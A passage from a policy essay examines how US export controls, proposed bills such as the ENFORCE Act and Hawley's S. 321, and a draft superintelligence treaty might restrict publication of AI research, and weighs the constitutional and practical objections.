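The ministry said that its controls would not cover technology already public through open weights or published literature, so China has adopted much the same limit as section 734.7. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule is final. Lutnick's order gave American developers a similar reason to publish early.

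If Beijing started refusing licences for its best models, a narrow American exception would become much more useful. Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay online, but the next advance in open weights might have to come from a company outside China, such as an American one or Mistral in France. BIS could then delay the spread of a dangerous ability by more than a few months, and American developers would have less reason to complain that a licence requirement handed the market to China. The two governments would also have something specific to negotiate, since each would be deciding which models its own companies could publish.

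## Proposals to control AI research before it is published

A licence requirement for model weights would not cover papers, methods or research code. Some members of Congress and some AI safety researchers want the government to control the research itself, in some cases before publication. How easily it could do so depends on the legal source of the two exclusions.

### Who can change the exclusions

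The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains neither exclusion. Its definition of technology (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, 2021) makes no exception for information that is public or soon will be.

BIS created the exclusions itself in Part 734 of its regulations, which it says is meant to "set forth the extent to which such legal authority has been exercised". The exclusions therefore reflect BIS's choice not to use all of its authority. BIS could narrow them by amending its own rules, as it has already done for computer files for making guns.

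Section 4817, the part of the Act on emerging technologies, also leaves the choice to officials. The copy published by FindLaw lists a few exceptions that the commerce secretary must respect, and fundamental research is not among them. The secretary "may include regulatory exceptions" beyond those. The Act exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedure, so BIS would not have to consult the public first, except under section 4817, which requires a comment period.

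Researchers had slightly more protection under the previous law. In *The Export Administration Act of 1979*, Congress declared a policy of sustaining scholars' ability "freely to communicate research findings" by publishing, teaching and attending conferences. The policy did not guarantee that freedom, because it applied only "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". But the Act also barred the government from requiring export licences except to carry out the Act's policies, which gave scientists a basis for challenging a licence requirement. The 2018 Act repealed the policy on scholarly communication and contains no equivalent.

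The 2018 Act directs the government to use controls only as far as necessary and to keep evaluating whether they harm American leadership in science. It also recognises that unilateral controls generally work less well on items that are widely available abroad. An official should weigh both points before restricting a training method that Chinese laboratories could replace with their own. But courts can rarely review BIS's decisions, so a researcher would have trouble enforcing these provisions.

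The best statutory protection for papers is the Berman Amendment, the exception for informational materials in the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA). Section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act extends that exception to all of BIS's powers under the Act. The exception would therefore have limited both powers that Lutnick cited against Anthropic, and the Harvard Law Review essay overstates the contrast between IEEPA and the EAR. But the President can override section 4813(b) by determining that a control is necessary for certain purposes, including preserving American military superiority, and could easily make that determination for AI research.

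### The House review of BIS

Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a review of BIS on December 7, 2023. The committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) lists "issuing new controls on fundamental research" among its recommendations.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argues that the fundamental-research exclusion is acting "more like a loophole". Its main example is a National Science Foundation grant that indirectly paid for research involving a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. The American recipient told the foundation that the grant was legal because the work was fundamental research. The recipient was probably right under the EAR, and the committee objects to the rules allowing this.

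The review also quotes Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, as saying that possible future publication is not enough reason to exempt research today. Her view directly challenges section 734.8. The review adds that the concept of fundamental research once covered mainly basic research but now includes applied work, so the government cannot see many of the exchanges it might want to limit.

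McCaul wanted President Biden to reform Directive 189, the Reagan policy on federally funded research, and Congress to put "adequate safeguards on fundamental research". The review does not specify those safeguards or propose controls on papers that are already public. It cites $600 billion a year in stolen intellectual property, but this has little to do with the exclusion, because people can steal research whether or not it is excluded from export controls. Reforming Directive 189 would not affect privately funded AI research. Congress has since mostly pursued McCaul's goal through conditions on research funding.

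### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 McCaul and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), known as the ENFORCE Act. The committee approved an amended version 43 to 3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), but the bill never became law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems, so an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. The bill would have let the President require licences for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as automated hacking or help with biological weapons. It would also have covered emerging technologies the government had identified as essential to national security.

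The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* defended the bill on the grounds that it imposed no new controls and only confirmed that BIS's authority extends to model weights. That is accurate about the bill's immediate effect but understates the power it would have created. As introduced, the bill allowed licence requirements for exports "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". It also covered "other activities that may support the design, development, production, use" of a listed system or technology.

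The provision does not mention publication, and the bill has no exception for it. Although a paper is not an AI system, the government could have identified a training method as an emerging technology, and explaining that method in public might then have counted as an activity that supports its use. BIS could have exempted published information, as it did in its chip restriction on US persons, but the bill did not require it to.

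The bill's last section, which looks like a technical update, could have narrowed the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials. The amendment does not protect exports controlled under certain sections of the 1979 Act, and the bill would have replaced those outdated references with section 1754 of the 2018 Act, the general source of BIS's licensing powers. If BIS had then put a training method on the control list, a paper about it could have lost its protection without any special determination by the President.

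### Senator Hawley's bill

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) plainly covers published information. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on January 29, 2025, without co-sponsors. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee that day, and LegiScan's *US SB321* (2025) shows no action since.

The bill would prohibit Americans from intentionally transferring "information relating to research of artificial intelligence" directly to China, to any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or to a Chinese citizen who works for one. A separate provision would ban exporting AI "intellectual property" to China. The bill defines that term to include "any work protected by a copyright", which covers nearly every research paper. Neither ban has an exception for published work, and the exclusions in the EAR would not apply because both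 bans would be new prohibitions outside the EAR.

An American who emailed a ten-year-old paper to a professor at Tsinghua could therefore break the law, as could a journal editor who sent a manuscript to a Huawei engineer for review. It is less clear whether posting a paper on arXiv would be illegal, since the author does not send it "directly" to anyone, but that word does not appear in the export ban. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations within 90 days and might exempt public posting, though the bill does not require it to.

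The bill also bans importing AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Read literally, this would stop an American laboratory from downloading DeepSeek's paper on GRPO. Violators of the research ban could be fined up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could stifle American research and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect. The import ban alone supports their point, because American companies would have to give up Chinese methods that everyone else could still use.

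### A bill about secrets

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15, 2026, and it went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill targets foreign companies that copy closed American models through unauthorised distillation. Officials would identify the companies, publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The President could also block their property.

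This bill does not cover published research. It protects a closed model's key technical information if the owner has "not willingly shared" it with third parties "or otherwise made publicly available" that information. An American company that published its training method would lose this protection for whatever it disclosed, much as it would lose trade secret protection.

The word "willingly" would also settle whether a stolen file counts as published, which BIS left unclear in section 734.7 of the EAR. If a thief posted a company's secret weights online, the owner would not have shared them willingly, so this bill would presumably still protect the model. BIS could add a similar condition to the EAR.

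### One paper under four designs

The bills leave a lot undefined, so it helps to test more specific designs on the earlier example of an American company's paper, which describes a method that halves the computing power needed to train a language model. Its authors want to discuss the method with a Chinese colleague in California, send a draft to a Swiss co-author, and then post the paper and code on arXiv. In this example, BIS has put the method on the control list and requires a licence for both China and Switzerland.

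| Design | Talk with the Chinese colleague | Draft to the Swiss co-author | Post on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current exclusions | No licence once the company has cleared the method for publication | No licence | No licence |
| Remove named AI subjects from the exclusions | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Limit fundamental research to universities | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Government review before frontier laboratories publish | Licence until the review is over | Depends on how the law treats drafts | Only after approval |
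| Research ban in the draft treaty | Research already illegal | Research already illegal | Research already illegal |

BIS could remove named subjects from the published-information and fundamental-research exclusions by rule, but it would have to amend more than sections 734.7 and 734.8. Part 734 also excludes printed books and periodicals, courses listed in university catalogues and published patent applications. If BIS left those exclusions in place, researchers could print a method in one of the named subjects in a journal and let readers scan it, as volunteers scanned PGP's printed source code.

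Defining the subject would be harder. A rule on "methods that reduce the cost of training" would cover a great deal of ordinary machine learning, including work on models that detect tumours in X-rays. Limiting the rule to methods tested on the largest models would exclude this paper, which reports results only on modest ones. The company has already left out the large-scale settings, which are subject to the EAR without any new rule.

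BIS could also limit the fundamental-research exclusion to universities by rule, reversing its 2016 decision to ignore where research takes place. The change would barely affect the paper, because section 734.7 would still exempt the draft and the arXiv post. The company would need a licence only for conversations about unpublished results. Once a draft existed, the company could make the Chinese colleague a co-author and send them the draft without a licence.

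This design would mostly inconvenience companies with foreign staff. A university group that found the same method could discuss it freely with the same Chinese citizen, and this difference in treatment makes little sense if the method is dangerous.

Under government review, the company would send the paper to an agency, which would approve it, ask for cuts or refuse. Congress would probably have to create the system, because BIS controls exports and has no general power to supervise what Americans publish in the United States. If the agency refused, the company would no longer be free to publish, and the method would stay subject to the EAR.

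A law limited to frontier laboratories would need to define them, perhaps by how much computing power they use, and would miss methods developed elsewhere. For example, Keller Jordan introduced the Muon optimizer in a personal blog post, which a rule for companies might not cover.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI systems far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 rule on weights. It would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

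The proposed treaty would prohibit both the experiments and the paper in the example, because a limit on computing power stops working if people keep finding ways to need less of it. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a training run at the treaty's limit two years from now would be as good as one that uses 3.6 × 10^25 operations today. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

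### The case for control

Open publication can undercut chip controls. Suppose the controls hold a Chinese laboratory to 100,000 advanced chips while an American company has 500,000, and the company develops a method that doubles the work each chip can do. If only the company has the method, its chips do the work of a million, and it leads by ten to one. If it publishes, the Chinese laboratory can use the method too, and the lead shrinks to five to one. The laboratory gains as much as if it had smuggled in another 100,000 chips. The government would prosecute the smuggling, but the EAR do not restrict the paper.

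Officials can later release a harmless paper they held back, with its authors losing some time and perhaps some credit, but they cannot recall a dangerous paper once it is published. The Fifth Circuit reasoned the same way about files for 3D-printing guns.

Advocates of control can cite the Corson panel's 1982 report, which did much to establish the policy of openness but accepted limits on unclassified research that met four conditions. An efficient training method arguably meets three of them: the field moves quickly from idea to application, the method is a production technique with civil and military uses, and it could soon help a rival's armed forces. The fourth condition, that the only sources are the United States and allies that protect the technology equally carefully, is much harder to meet because Chinese laboratories publish so many methods.

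### The constitutional problem

Requiring a licence to publish a paper would be a prior restraint on the kind of speech that the First Amendment protects most clearly. The government defended its controls on encryption programs by arguing that it was regulating a tool, an argument it could not easily make about papers. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government warned of harm to national security.

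The government's best precedent is a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, who had worked out the bomb's basic design from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen comes up with it. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, largely because he feared that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

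The order lasted about six months. That September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then published the article. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

The government would have a weaker case for controlling AI papers than it had in United States v. Progressive (1979). Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. A paper on cheaper training also could lead to a disaster only if someone obtained the chips, trained a model and misused it.

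Hawley's ban on collaboration is easier to defend than a ban on publishing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban Americans from giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But the Court stressed that people could still speak independently about those groups. The case also concerned a short list of violent organisations, whereas Hawley's bill covers every university and company in China.

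The treaty would not avoid the problem, because the United States cannot use a treaty to override the Bill of Rights. A limit on very large training runs would probably survive a constitutional challenge because it would regulate conduct. Forbidding a mathematician to work out a better optimiser on paper and tell people about it would be much harder to justify.

### Judging a method in advance

Reviewers would often not know which papers matter. *Attention Is All You Need* was mainly about machine translation. An official who read it in 2017 would have seen a faster translation system, and would have needed remarkable foresight to recognize it as the basis of a strategic technology and keep it secret.

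Papers can also seem more important than they are. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Jean Kaddour and colleagues retested several methods that were supposed to make training more efficient. The gains vanished when they compared the methods with properly tuned ordinary training. Experts disagree even about Muon. Moonshot reported that it halved the necessary compute, but Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that the advantage of such optimisers shrank as models grew, to about 10 percent at 1.2 billion parameters. An official with a 30-day deadline has little chance of judging a paper's importance correctly if specialists can't agree after months of experiments.

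The number of papers would also make it difficult to review research before publication. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. McCaul's own review describes BIS as short of technical experts, and it quotes a think tank's finding that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. BIS would therefore either approve nearly everything or create a very long queue.

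A case from bird flu research, a much smaller field than AI, suggests that judging AI papers before publication would be difficult. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended cutting key details from two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Three months later, after seeing revised versions and more information, it recommended publishing both. The board had only two papers to consider and some of the country's best biologists to advise it.

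### Safety research and recruitment

A rule that covers research on capabilities but exempts research on safety is difficult to write because the two often overlap. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Their aim was to make systems do what people intend, but companies later used the technique to turn raw language models into useful chatbots, which made it commercially valuable. A reviewer could have classified the paper as either safety or capabilities research.

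Cheaper training also helps safety researchers directly. A university group with a few dozen chips can run experiments it could not otherwise afford, including training a model to deceive and testing whether anyone can detect the deception. If only the companies know the efficient methods, outsiders will find it harder to check the companies' safety claims.

Researchers also want credit for their work. In 2016 Apple, one of the most secretive technology companies, began to let its AI researchers publish, and many people in the field thought it had to do so to hire them. Government review would also make collaboration harder for the many AI researchers who are not American citizens, since a colleague might need a licence before talking to them. Some would work in London, Zurich or Beijing instead.

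### The advocates' replies

A review of AI papers before publication could avoid the worst constitutional faults of the old encryption rules if it covered only a handful of companies, had a deadline of a few weeks, and required the government to go to court to keep a paper secret. A voluntary system would avoid most of the legal difficulty. American cryptographers tried one in the early 1980s. They could send papers to the National Security Agency for comment and were free to ignore its advice.

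Advocates can also answer the objection that reviewers cannot predict which papers will prove important, as with the transformer, which was introduced in a paper on translation. The law could require companies to report their own measurements, since a frontier laboratory usually knows how much compute a method saved on its largest models. If laboratories reported only savings above, say, 30 percent, officials would see a few dozen papers a year instead of 21,000. They would miss some important ideas, but the control could still be useful.

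The recruitment objection looks weaker than it did in 2016, because the leading laboratories already hold back much of their best work and have no obvious trouble hiring. An advocate of controls could add that trusted researchers could still share safety results with each other during a review, though this would help large laboratories more than an unvetted graduate student.

These replies make a narrow review of frontier laboratories much more plausible than Hawley's bill or a ban on named subjects, but they also reduce what the review could achieve. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep methods that offer large, proven savings secret, so the government would mostly be blocking papers that companies didn't plan to publish. The review would make a real difference only if a company wanted to release such a method and no foreign laboratory was close to finding it.

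Even then, a refusal would only delay a rival until it found the method independently, for example eight months later. It would also keep the method from every American university and start-up. That might be justified for a method that made a huge difference, such as a tenfold cut in training costs. The case for stopping publication is weak for a method that halves training costs, because the field ordinarily makes that much progress in four or five months.
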